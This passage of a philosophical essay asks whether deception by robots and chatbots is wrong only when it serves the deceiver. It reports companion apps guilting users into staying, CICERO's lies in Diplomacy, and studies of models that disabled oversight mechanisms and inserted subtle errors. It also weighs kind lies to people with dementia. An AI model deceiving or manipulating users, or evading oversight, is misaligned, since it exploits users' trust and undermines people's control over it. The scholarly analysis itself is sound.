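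The 37.4% counts manipulative replies, not all of which are deceptive. About a third of them suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A polite host might say the same, and nothing in it is false. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as in "I exist solely for you, remember?" These replies, about 8% of the 1,000, are the closest to "I'll be sad if you switch me off".

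De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot the researchers had built and then say goodbye to it. The chatbot gave each person one of six answers, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's answer to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards (seconds) | Average messages sent afterwards |
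|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| It demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| It needs the user and begs her to stay | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative answers kept people in the conversation longer than the friendly goodbye did. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear one more thing, and anger helped explain why all five answers drew more messages. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative answer. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving; one person answered the chatbot's plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

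The plea therefore kept people a little longer, apparently without convincing many of them that the chatbot would suffer. More than half of those who replied were polite, perhaps because people dislike leaving while somebody is talking to them. But the participants had known this chatbot for only fifteen minutes, and someone who has lived with a robot for two years might well feel guilty. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but the researchers did not test the plea again.

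### Who chose the farewells

De Freitas and colleagues don't establish where the apps' replies come from, but they mention optimisation, developers' instructions to the model and side effects of fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) as possible sources. They also don't know whether the designers are aware of how common the replies are.

The own-ends claim treats these possibilities differently. If a developer told the model to keep people from leaving by claiming to need them, the case is like version A. If the company trained the model on whatever kept people chatting, the case is like version C. If the model learned to be clingy from romantic fiction, without serving anybody's purpose, the case is more like the joke in version D.

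On some of the apps, the deception may also come from users who design characters. Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by its users, and on three of the apps the researchers picked popular characters at random. A boyfriend character may beg people to stay because another user designed him to be jealous.

De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's zero manipulative responses as support for the idea that design intent influences how an app behaves. The result shows that an app can let people leave without manipulating them. But Flourish is only one app, with a different purpose from the rest, and its record doesn't show whether the other companies made their apps clingy on purpose or just failed to remove clinginess they hadn't put there.

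Some of the replies may not serve the companies' interests. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 43 after the promise of one more thing. These are stated intentions, and real customers may behave differently. If they don't, a company that had thought carefully about its own interests would drop the plea and keep the promise. Apps still send pleas, which suggests that some companies look only at how long each session lasts, or that nobody chose these replies.

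Since the findings came out in August 2025, it has been harder for companies to claim they didn't know. A company that knows about the begging and keeps it for the extra minutes is in the same position as the maker in version A.

### A test of what a system intends

If no person intended the false belief, perhaps the software did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of intention for both people and machines. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he would still have started the fire if the car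 were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

Suppose that 30% of owners leave the robot on after it says "I'll be sad if you switch me off", and 10% after it says "Good night." The software's only goal is for as many owners as possible to leave the robot on, so it chooses the first message. Now suppose that every owner who hears "Good night" already believes the robot will be sad if switched off, perhaps from reading the manual.

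If 30% of owners now leave the robot on after "Good night", the sad farewell no longer has an advantage. Its only advantage was that it produced the belief, so the software intended the belief. If the figure is still 10%, the sad farewell must work in some other way, perhaps by charming people, and the belief was a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

The figure might also rise to 20%, so that the belief explains half of the difference. For such cases, Ward and colleagues have a second definition, under which an outcome is intended if it belongs to a group of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good, and no smaller part of the group would be enough. Their example is a woman who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, though none of these alone would have persuaded her.

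The sad farewell might also make owners feel that they owe the robot an answer. If guaranteeing either the belief or this feeling raises the figure for "Good night" to 20%, and guaranteeing both raises it to 30%, the software intended both. If guaranteeing the feeling alone raises it to 30%, the software did not intend the belief. In the companion-app experiment, many people who wrote back were polite and none of the effect came from guilt, which suggests that this second case could occur with a plea, at least in a short conversation.

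The test also depends on how the agent represents the situation. The software in version C may record only which phrase the robot used and how long it stayed on afterwards. If nothing in the software represents what owners believe, it can't intend them to believe anything. A large language model perhaps can, because it has learned a great deal about how people think. Two machines could then say the same sentence, with no difference the owner could hear, even though only one of them intended the owner to believe it.

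Because it is hard to tell how an AI system represents the world, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They tried this on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention.

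The same method gave a stranger result with GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. An observer therefore needs to know how the system understands the situation and avoid changing its goals by accident.

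Even without these problems, the behavioural test would be awkward to apply to the robot. If "Good night" does exactly as well as the sad farewell, nothing would make software that only maximises the percentage switch back. Ward and colleagues' proof that the two versions of their test agree depends on the assumption that an agent departs from its default behaviour only when it does strictly better that way. They also say it is unclear how far language models fit their description of an agent that reliably chooses its best option.

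### Goals without interests

Some researchers think such tests define "intention" too broadly. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, has warned against saying that AI systems believe, know or intend things. Sætra thinks a machine's goals are simply the ones its designers gave it.

Functionalists reply that what matters about a mental state is its role, so a machine can have something close enough to a goal without a mind like ours. Isaac told Gizmodo that he couldn't see what consciousness has to do with lying. If people think that conscience restrains human liars, he said, a robot with a component that does the same job is as safe, or as frightening, as a lying human. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception*, leave open whether AI systems literally have beliefs or goals. They think it is enough, when judging risks, to ask whether the system's behaviour would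 count as deceptive in a human.

One example is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta tried to make it honest, partly by training it on truthful messages. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone moved into the North Sea. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had planned the attack before it made the promise, so a later change of plan can't explain what it did. It is hard to describe this without saying that CICERO was trying to mislead England.

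CICERO told another falsehood after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped it gain the player's trust. But CICERO may simply have been imitating what human players write. To apply Ward's test, we would need to know whether CICERO would still have given this excuse to a player who already trusted it.

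Later research has found deception in models with much wider uses. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which several leading models of the time disabled oversight mechanisms and put subtle errors into their work. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues found that training designed to prevent such scheming reduced but did not eliminate it. Starace and colleagues explain the deception as a means to an end, since openness would have made the models' objectives harder to pursue.

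According to Starace and colleagues, nobody had asked the models to deceive and no reward had encouraged it. It is hard to be sure about the reward, because training that rewards a model for finishing its tasks may also reward it for hiding how it did so. Even so, no person in these experiments meant to profit from a false belief, so if there was a deceiver, it was the model.

Even if a model can be a deceiver, the own-ends claim also depends on whether the deception served its *interests*. If having a goal is enough to have interests, CICERO deceived England in its own interests, because it was trying to win. But then the claim would no longer excuse the carer in version B. If having interests means that things can go well or badly for the deceiver, the claim excuses the carer, but it also excuses every machine that has no welfare of its own, however regularly it misleads people.

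A defender of the claim could avoid this by treating the machine and the company as a unit. In version C, the software might then supply the intention and the company the interest, just as a carer and a maker might each supply part of a deception. The claim would then cover many commercial cases again. This would help much less when a model conceals errors from the company that built it, because the company is then one of the victims.

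### Whether people think a robot can lie

Ordinary speakers seem less troubled than philosophers by the idea of a lying robot. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to see the manager, Mary. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he tells the guest she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In some versions Mary was in her office, and in others she had just gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

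When Ken's statement was false, 92% of participants said he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. In every version, about three-quarters or more thought Ken had intended to deceive the guest, although in the accidentally true version they were more likely to say so of the human. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

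Participants read what Ken knew and thought, which made these answers easier to give. They might not credit a real robot with the same thoughts. Kneer also asked how much blame Ken deserved, but not how much the hotel or the robot's maker deserved. This may be why his participants blamed the robot, while Rosero's usually blamed developers.

Ken lies for Mary's benefit. If deception is wrong because the deceiver manipulates people for its own ends, Ken does nothing wrong unless he also hopes to please his boss. That motive is more natural for an employee than for a robot, so if people judged lies mainly by whether the liar had something to gain, one might expect them to blame the human more. Participants in Kneer's experiment didn't, but Kneer had not designed it to test this, and they may never have thought about what Ken stood to gain.

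## Deceiving people for their own good

Ken, the hotel receptionist in Kneer's story, lies to a guest for his manager's sake. People sometimes deceive someone for that person's own good, as when a nurse tells a frightened patient that a procedure won't hurt. This is called *paternalistic deception*. If deception is wrong only when the deceiver means to gain from it, then paternalistic deception is never wrong when the deceiver has nothing to gain, however serious the matter and however able the other person is to handle the truth.

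### The defence of kind lies

In their interview with Gizmodo, Bridewell and Isaac defend lies that help people get along. Isaac's favourite example is office small talk, where he might claim to care about a colleague's sports team when he really cares about showing interest in the colleague. Bridewell thinks that robots working as guides, nurses or teammates will have to display humanlike emotions to communicate well. Since nobody has settled whether robots can have emotions, he is willing to call any such robot deceptive. On that view, a ban on deception would rule out a robot nurse with a sympathetic voice.

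Some of the standard examples don't involve paternalism, because the lie helps someone other than the person deceived. Isaac's robot misdirects a murderer, and a person in one of Danaher's examples lies to the Nazi authorities about Jews hiding in the basement. Such a lie can be right because the person who hears it would use the truth to kill somebody, which is no reason to lie to a harmless old woman about her own life.

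Bridewell and Isaac tell a more relevant story about themselves. Will asks Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair, being a good friend, says he is the best. Will believes him and auditions for *American Idol*, where the judges laugh until they cry. Alistair wanted nothing for himself, and the compliment would have been harmless if Will had sung only in the shower. But people act on what they believe, and someone who lies out of kindness can't always predict what they will do.

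Bridewell also says that nobody is forced to believe what they hear, because people can weigh the source and the content. This argument is a better defence of lying to competent adults, who least need protecting from the truth, than of lying to people with advanced dementia, who may be unable to weigh either.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose group has built robots that hide from enemies and feign strength, gives two cases in which deception benefits the person deceived. In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), he suggests that a robot might deceive someone who panics during a rescue, or a patient with dementia, to improve that person's chances of survival. He thinks the intention in such cases is good, but leaves open whether anyone should give a robot this ability.

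The rescue is the more convincing case. Suppose a robot tells a man trapped under a collapsed building that the medics are two minutes away, when they are really twenty. He can do nothing useful with the truth, and panic could kill him. The deception ends within the hour, and somebody can then explain it to him. Everyday care is seldom like this, because the deception may go on for years and the person usually has decisions to make.

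Esposito, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboLeaks*, propose a compromise in which a robot lies for its user's benefit but shows the seemingly involuntary signs of a human liar, such as fidgeting or extra blinking. They suggest trying this in a problem-solving game with students, and hope the signs will limit the loss of trust. But a student who reads the signs correctly isn't deceived, and a confused patient would probably miss them.

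### Matthias's conditions

Matthias argues in *Robot Lies in Health Care* that a robot's deception is permissible only if it meets four criteria, so good intentions alone are not enough. He derives the criteria from how deception affects a user's trust and autonomy, and from how it can erode people's trust in communication. He thinks deception that meets all four is sometimes even "morally indicated", much as a drug is indicated for an illness.

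By these criteria, deception can be wrong even when the deceiver is not pursuing its own ends. A carer who deceives someone purely out of kindness may still leave that person less able to run their own life or rely on what they hear. Concern for autonomy can also be a reason to deceive. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, mention a rehabilitation system that understated people's effort to them, which led them to try harder and recover better. A patient who regains the use of her hand this way has more control over her life. Her therapist could also ask her at the start whether she minds if the machine sometimes misreports her effort.

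### What a competent person loses

Doctors often mislead patients for the patients' own good. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) cites a survey in which over 55% of doctors described prognoses more positively than the facts warranted, and over 10% told patients explicit lies.

Suppose a doctor tells a competent woman with about six weeks to live that she probably has a year. He gains nothing by lying and wants her last weeks to be happy. She puts off visiting her sister until the spring and dies in February. The doctor has still wronged her, because it was up to her how to spend her last weeks and his lie kept her from deciding sensibly. He would have wronged her in the same way even if she had been content to stay at home.

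In her book *Lying* (1978), Bok asks the liar to consider how the lie looks to the person deceived. People who discover that someone lied to them about something important resent that they couldn't choose based on the best information available, and a kind motive doesn't give them back that choice. Bok also thinks that liars judge their own lies too generously, seeing the immediate good they hope to do but overlooking harms such as damage to trust. She therefore wants people to look for a truthful alternative before they consider a lie. For example, the doctor could have asked the woman how much she wanted to know.

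Some patients want comfort more than accuracy. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the psychologist Emma Levine thinks cancer patients may prefer false hope to silence, because silence gives them no comfort. This gives doctors a reason to find out what a particular patient wants, but it doesn't entitle them to assume that the patient would rather not know.

The doctor's conduct is objectionable because he deceived the woman, though a defender of the own-ends claim might say that his fault was paternalism and that deception was only his method. He overrode her judgement by giving her a false prognosis. If he had told her the truth and persuaded her to stay at home, he would have done her no wrong.

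### Comfort that rests on a mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has a different objection that applies even when nobody has a decision to make. In a 2006 article that Coeckelbergh quotes, he and Linda Sparrow argue that people are not better off merely for believing that someone cares for them or loves them, "when in fact these beliefs are false". On this view, a robot that makes a lonely woman feel loved does not give her what she wants, which is for someone to love her.

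This point has force even without robots. Suppose a widower longs to hear from his estranged son, and his daughters pay an actor to phone every Sunday in the son's voice. The calls make him happy, he never finds out, and the daughters gain nothing. Most people would think something has gone badly wrong in his life, even though he feels fine. Someone who thinks well-being consists only of pleasant feelings will disagree, and must say that the actor's calls are as good for him as the son's would be.

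The Sparrows also say that failing to see the world accurately is "a (minor) moral failure". This is much less persuasive, because it implies that the person deceived is at fault. A woman with dementia who mistakes a robot for a living animal has not neglected a duty.

How far the objection applies to robots depends on whether the comfort they give comes from a false belief. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study from 2020, older adults spent time with a robot that displayed emotions, and 79% of those who answered said it wasn't deceptive. The other 21% all had medium or high attachment to it. People can apparently see that a robot's feelings are a pretence and still grow attached to it. If so, its makers have less need to deceive people in order to comfort them.

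Believing that a robot has feelings can also be a burden. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robot coaches for older people, mentions that some users may worry that their robot will forget them while they are away from home. Anyone who deceives people for their own good has to consider such worries as well as the comfort the deception brings.

### When the person has advanced dementia

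The case against paternalistic deception is weaker when the person can no longer use the truth. A woman with advanced dementia asks when her husband, who died three years ago, will be home. If someone tells her he is dead, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, then forget and ask again an hour later. The truth doesn't help her plan or come to terms with his death. The woman with six weeks to live could have used the truth to arrange a visit, and she would have remembered it the next day.

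This doesn't make every well-meant lie to a person with dementia acceptable. Dementia develops gradually, and someone who can't manage her money may still know whether she wants a bath. A lie can also have bad effects the liar didn't expect. If a robot tells her that her husband will be home soon, she may wait by the front door all evening.

The robot can often say something truthful instead. It can say "You must miss him. What was he like?" without telling her either that he is dead or that he is coming home. She may still believe that he is alive, and on a broad definition the robot is deceiving her by not correcting her, but it encourages her mistake less than it would by lying.

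People can also say in advance what they want. Someone newly diagnosed with dementia could tell her family whether to correct her if she later thinks her dead husband is alive. A lie she agreed to while competent takes away much less of her say than one a carer thinks up.

Professionals who work with such patients are uneasy about robots even when nobody lies. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* reports that one interviewee had seen older people with dementia mistake robots shaped like pets or babies for real ones. Another, a doctor who took pride in being honest, felt that using robots meant deceiving people.

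### What people think of robots that lie

The question about the dead husband comes from one of three stories used in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero et al., 2024). In that online study, 498 people each read one of the stories.

In the first, a household robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, and tells her that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, Alex rents a holiday house where a cleaning robot secretly records video. In the third, researchers have put a robot in a home goods store to see how the staff react to it. While helping Anita carry a couch, the robot complains that it will be sore tomorrow, so she tells it to stop and asks a colleague to help instead.

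Participants rated their approval from −100 to +100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also said whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive.

| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Participants who thought nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to spare Maria | 22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| Feigned pain in the store | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |

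Participants found the lie to Maria and the feigned pain about equally deceptive, but their approval of the two differed by 62 points. Their disapproval evidently wasn't proportional to how deceptive they found the behavior. Those who justified the lie usually said it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. Approval of the lie also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points.

In the recording story, 111 of the 161 participants thought the owner or manager of the house was also deceptive, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, most people named nobody besides the robot. In Maria's story, 36 named a programmer or developer. In the store story, 21 named the programmer or creator, and 17 named Anita or her colleagues. Most participants blamed a third party only for the secret recording, and there they mostly blamed the owner. News coverage of the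 study nevertheless reported that participants usually blamed third parties such as developers.

The approval scores fall in the order we might expect from the own-ends claim, because the lie helps Maria while the recording presumably serves the owner. But the study doesn't isolate self-interest, because the stories also differ in their setting, their victim (a woman with Alzheimer's disease, a tourist and a shop worker) and their kind of deception (a lie about the world, a pretended feeling and a hidden camera). People may object to the camera because it invades Alex's privacy, whoever benefits from it. Participants also weren't told what the video was for, and some supposed it was meant to protect the house from robbers.

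A cleaner test would keep Maria and her question the same and vary only the reason for the lie. One group would read that the robot's makers wanted to spare her grief, and another would read that the makers wanted her to order dinner for two from a company that pays them.

In early 2023, Cruz and colleagues surveyed Americans about a teacher who deceives a learner, always for the learner's benefit. The teacher was a human in one survey and a robot in the other two, one of which added videos. In one scenario, the teacher falsely encourages a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills. In another, the teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into a swimming pool.

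Only 24% of answers accepted the false encouragement about pills from a human, 14% from a robot, and 23% from a robot in the survey with videos. People were more tolerant when the teacher secretly let an older person win at Connect 4, which 62% of answers accepted from a human and 60% from a robot in the survey without videos. Some who objected thought it was patronising.

People objected to the lies about pills and the pool even though neither lie was selfish, which suggests they don't think only selfish deception is wrong. Those who objected to the lie about pills mostly feared a fatal mistake. With the pool, many also worried that the child would be traumatised or would stop trusting the teacher. The surveys therefore mostly show that good intentions don't excuse a lie that could do serious harm. Cruz and colleagues warn against comparing their scenarios directly, because they differ in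 more than the level of risk.

### Changing who gains from a lie

Levine and Schweitzer's 2014 experiments come closer to isolating the deceiver's gain, although all their liars are human. In the first, 196 people judged a player called the Sender. The Sender sees that a computer has picked the number 4 and tells a partner which number it picked. The partner, who knows nothing else, then chooses a number. If the partner chooses 4, the Sender gets $2 and the partner gets nothing. Otherwise the Sender gets $1.75 and the partner gets $1. By lying, the Sender therefore gives up 25 cents so that the partner can have a dollar.

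Participants rated the Sender on seven-point scales. Those who read about a lie rated the Sender's moral character 5.03, compared with 4.30 among those who read about an honest message. The lying Sender scored higher for kindness (5.36 against 3.98) but lower for honesty (3.50 against 5.06).

The honest Sender kept an extra 25 cents, which cost the partner a dollar, so participants may have been objecting to stinginess more than approving of lies. The second experiment dealt with this partly by having the computer sometimes replace the Sender's message. This let Levine and Schweitzer separate the Sender's intention from the outcome, and they found that judgements depended heavily on intention, not outcome.

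The third experiment varied the payments separately. The amounts below are what each player gains or loses when the Sender lies instead of telling the truth.

| Sender | Partner | How people judged the lie |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Immoral |
| Loses $0.25 | No change | Immoral |
| No change | Gains $1 | Moral |
| Loses $0.25 | Gains $1 | Moral |

The first two rows count against the own-ends claim as an account of what people think. These liars gained no money and cost their partners nothing, yet participants thought the lies immoral. Helping the person deceived made a lie acceptable. Levine and Schweitzer conclude that people don't care how a lie affects the liar, but no Sender in this experiment made money by lying. The selfish lie in the second experiment earned the Sender 25 cents but cost the partner a dollar, so people could have objected to either the gain or the loss.

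A later set of experiments, *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015), included lies that benefit both sides. In the first study, 125 people played a similar game with a coin toss, in which their partner told either a lie that helped them but cost the partner 25 cents, or a selfish truth. They then played a trust game with the same partner, in which they could keep some money or pass it on. Any money they passed on grew, and the partner decided how much to give back. People passed more money to partners who had lied. In another study, the same happened when the lie benefited both sides, so the liar's own gain doesn't seem to undo the effect of a helpful lie on trust.

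Levine and Schweitzer then varied the motive separately from the lie. Deception itself had no effect on how much money people passed on, but good intentions had a large effect. In their last study, players decided whether to rely on what someone said or to check it. Helpful liars did worse in this game, because people trusted their goodwill but not what they said. This is a problem for a care robot, whose user needs to believe it when it says that the stove is off.

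### Approval and permission

These ratings don't show whether a lie is permissible. A majority can approve of something that wrongs the person it happens to, and the people who judged the lie to Maria were not in her position. The money games also leave out most of what is troubling about paternalism. Almost anyone would rather have a dollar than nothing, so the liar doesn't have to decide what is good for the partner. A doctor who hides a prognosis has to make that decision for the patient and may be wrong.

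Approval can still be useful evidence about what people would accept for themselves. In later research by Levine that Chicago Booth describes, people approved of lies more when the truth seemed less valuable and more harmful. Many accepted lying to someone who was emotionally fragile, near death or likely to find the truth confusing, or lying about something the person couldn't control. They held similar views when they imagined being deceived themselves. These findings give some support to the lie to Maria, but much less to lying to a competent woman about something she could change. Such evidence can't replace asking the person concerned, if she can answer.

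### Version B

Under the own-ends claim, the carer in version B does nothing wrong by having the robot say "I'll be sad if you switch me off" so that its owner will stay up to take her pills.

If the owner is competent, the carer has wronged her. She may have a reason for going to bed early, perhaps that the late pills make her feel sick, and the carer has bypassed it without asking about it. The robot could have honestly told her that her pills were due at ten, or the carer could have asked the doctor whether she could take them earlier. The owner might well have agreed to either.

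The maker in version A still seems to have behaved worse, because it exploits the owner's sympathy for money and has no concern for her health. A serious danger could also change how we judge the carer. If missing a single dose could kill the owner, and she was too confused that evening to listen to a warning, the lie would be much like the one told to the man under the collapsed building.

Suppose instead that the owner has advanced dementia, lives with her daughter and switches off the robot every evening before it can remind her about the pills. She no longer understands what they are for, and truthful reminders upset her. A false remark that keeps her up for half an hour may then be permissible, but "I'll be sad" is a bad choice. It makes her responsible for a machine's feelings, and she may lie awake worrying about it after she has taken the pills and the robot is off. Suggesting "Let's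 listen to some music before bed" might work just as well without telling her anything false.

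## Using people and betraying their trust

A carer who lies to a competent woman so that she will take her pills can wrong her without gaining anything. Still, a deceiver's purpose seems to matter, and most people would think worse of a company that told her the same lie for money. Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy offers one explanation. A person who believes a lie often serves a purpose she doesn't know about and so can't agree to.

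### A purpose she can't agree to

Kant wrote in 1785 that people must never treat one another merely as means. He did not object to people using each other in ordinary ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* mentions waiters who use customers to get tips and customers who use waiters to get a meal. But Kant did object to a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender, Kant says, "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment.

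The philosopher Korsgaard, in *What's Wrong With Lying?*, takes the word "cannot" literally. Her example is a borrower who asks for $50 and falsely promises to return it next week. The lender thinks he is lending her the money for a week, but he is really helping her keep it. Korsgaard thinks the borrower wrongs him even if he would have given her the money had she told him the truth, because she took the decision away from him. It is like stealing a man's voter registration card and then voting for the candidate he would have chosen.

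The lender might also see through the promise and hand over the money anyway. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, replies that the lender is then giving a present, or only pretending to accept the promise. This suggests that an action treats someone merely as a means if it works only because she can't stop it, as in a mugging, or doesn't know what is going on, as in a lie. The liar thinks about the other person's reason as if it were a machine, asking which lever will produce the result he wants.

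The philosopher Onora O'Neill asks whether the deceived person could have withheld consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a repairman who tricks a customer into paying for expensive work on a fridge. The customer can refuse the repair, but he can't refuse to be lied to about the fridge.

The owner in version A is in this customer's position. She hears the robot say "I'll be sad if you switch me off" and thinks she is deciding whether to spare its feelings. The maker put the line there to get her to renew her subscription. Because she doesn't know this, she can't refuse to be influenced that way. Her inability to refuse explains more of what is wrong with the deception than the maker's profit does, because honest sellers make a profit too.

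### Kind deceivers

The Kantian argument does not depend on who benefits. Korsgaard tests it on lies told for the hearer's own good, because selfish and malicious lies often involve some other wrong. If there is something wrong with lying as such, it should still be wrong when the liar means well and nobody else is affected. Korsgaard thinks it is, and even says that lies for someone's own good are "in a way worse than others", because people have a special right to decide what is good for them.

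Korsgaard describes a philanthropist who wants to give money to people who meet certain criteria, and who finds them by going to their doors and pretending to conduct a survey. He is generous and gains nothing, yet she considers his method underhanded. If a householder sees through him and lies to get some of the money, Korsgaard finds no grounds for calling that lie impermissible. She holds that people may resist liars "because of their methods, not because of their purposes".

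Kant's argument therefore supports only part of the own-ends claim. It explains why using a false belief to steer a person wrongs her, which is the concern behind the second condition. It does not support the third condition, that the deceiver must be acting for his own benefit, because the carer in version B hides her purpose from the owner just as the maker does in version A.

Korsgaard allows kind lies only where it would also be right to use force, mainly with people who cannot use their own reason. This comparison is a useful check on the carer in version B, even though many will find it too strict because a lie seems gentler than force. If the owner is competent, the carer presumably wouldn't physically hold her in her chair until ten o'clock, so the carer should at least wonder why it is all right to keep her there with a made-up feeling.

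### How far the argument reaches

The Kantian test seems to condemn too much. Suppose a man is planning a surprise party for his wife and lies to his sister-in-law about where he will be on Saturday, because she can't keep a secret. She has no chance to refuse her part in the plan, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers doubt he is treating her merely as a means. In a case from Derek Parfit, someone saves a witness's life by telling a lie to an unwitting messenger, who passes it on to a killer. The messenger couldn't have played his part if he had known about it, but it is hard to believe that anyone has wronged him.

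One way to allow such cases is to ask whether the person could rationally have shared the purpose. The sister-in-law could, because she has nothing against a surprise party. The owner in version A might not be able to, for example if renewing the robot would cost the £120 she has set aside for a train journey to see her sister. She can't sensibly pursue both the journey and the maker's goal of getting that money, and if she wouldn't give up the journey, the maker is using her merely as a means. In version B, the carer wants her to take her pills, and she probably wants that too.

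So this reading does separate the maker from the carer, but by whether their aims conflict with what the owner wants rather than by who gains. The maker's greed wouldn't conflict with anything she wanted if she had plenty of money and was happy to renew. But even the carer's kind aim would conflict with her wishes if the late pills made her sick and she was determined to skip them. The reading also has trouble with competitions, because two tennis players can't both pursue the goal of one of them winning the title, yet neither wrongs the other by trying to win.

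The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that deception takes away anyone's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, she notes that a manipulator typically needs the victim to make her own decision. An owner who leaves a robot on to spare its feelings does make a decision. But people who decide based on false information are less able to get what they want. The robot has no feelings, so the owner's decision cannot achieve its purpose.

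Wilson, in *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics*, objects instead that if interfering with someone's judgement is so serious, it is odd to worry only about people who do it deliberately. Suppose a woman asks a stranger the way to a job interview, and he sends her in the wrong direction, either because he wants the job himself or because he can't be bothered to think about his answer. Wilson thinks the deliberate lie is worse, but that both answers are wrong on the same general grounds, because both show too little concern for her ability to run her own life. On this view, the company in version D may have wronged the owner through carelessness alone.

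### Two makers of the same robot

Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista as a mere tool for getting coffee and would treat her in whatever way suited him. He pays for his coffee only because paying happens to suit him. His attitude is appalling, but he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. Perhaps a deceiver's selfish purpose likewise reflects badly on the deceiver without affecting whether the deception is permissible.

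Judith Jarvis Thomson argued for a general version of this point. A pilot in wartime asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory that stands near a children's hospital. Thomson thought it would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on his intentions. He wants to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about any of them by looking into his own mind. Markoc, in a thesis on intention, groups her with T. M. Scanlon as a defender of the "irrelevance thesis".

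Their opponents accept the doctrine of double effect. McMahan (2009) states that the doctrine implies a wrongful intention can make an act impermissible even if the same act would be permissible with an acceptable intention. He recalls that when he was an editor of the journal *Ethics*, between 2000 and 2007, several younger philosophers dismissed the doctrine in a footnote as something no reasonable person could take seriously.

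Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, accepts that intention seems to matter. For example, tactical bombing seems different from a terrorist campaign even if both kill the same number of civilians. Grover, in a review also called *Moral Dimensions*, explains that Scanlon separates the permissibility of an action, which rarely depends on the agent's reasons, from its meaning, which does. Blame depends on the meaning. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, gives the example of a tyrant who does the right thing by sparing an innocent man from torture, but deserves no admiration because he does it purely for publicity.

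A comparison of two hypothetical robot makers, an exploiter and a joker, can test whether the deceiver's aim matters. Each sells 1,000 of the same robot, with the same manual, and every robot says "I'll be sad if you switch me off." The exploiter wrote the line to get renewals, while the joker wrote it to make people laugh. Both have seen market research predicting that 100 of their 1,000 owners will believe the line and that 40 of those will pay £120 to renew because of it. Each company therefore makes an extra £4,800, but only the exploiter wrote the line for that purpose.

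According to the own-ends claim, the exploiter's deception may be wrong but the joker's can't be. This is hard to defend on Scanlon's view. If the exploiter shouldn't ship the robot because 40 people will pay to protect feelings that don't exist, the joker has the same reason not to ship it. If the own-ends claim were true, an owner could examine the robot, her bank statement and everything that had happened to her and still not know whether she had been wronged. The exploiter deserves more blame, but how much blame someone deserves is a separate question from whether the deception is wrong. A defender of the own-ends claim could say only that selfish deceivers are worse people, or more to blame, which is close to the modest thesis that a selfish motive makes a wrong worse.

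A selfish aim may also be a sign that the deception will continue. Scanlon can accept this, because the intention then matters only as evidence of what will happen.

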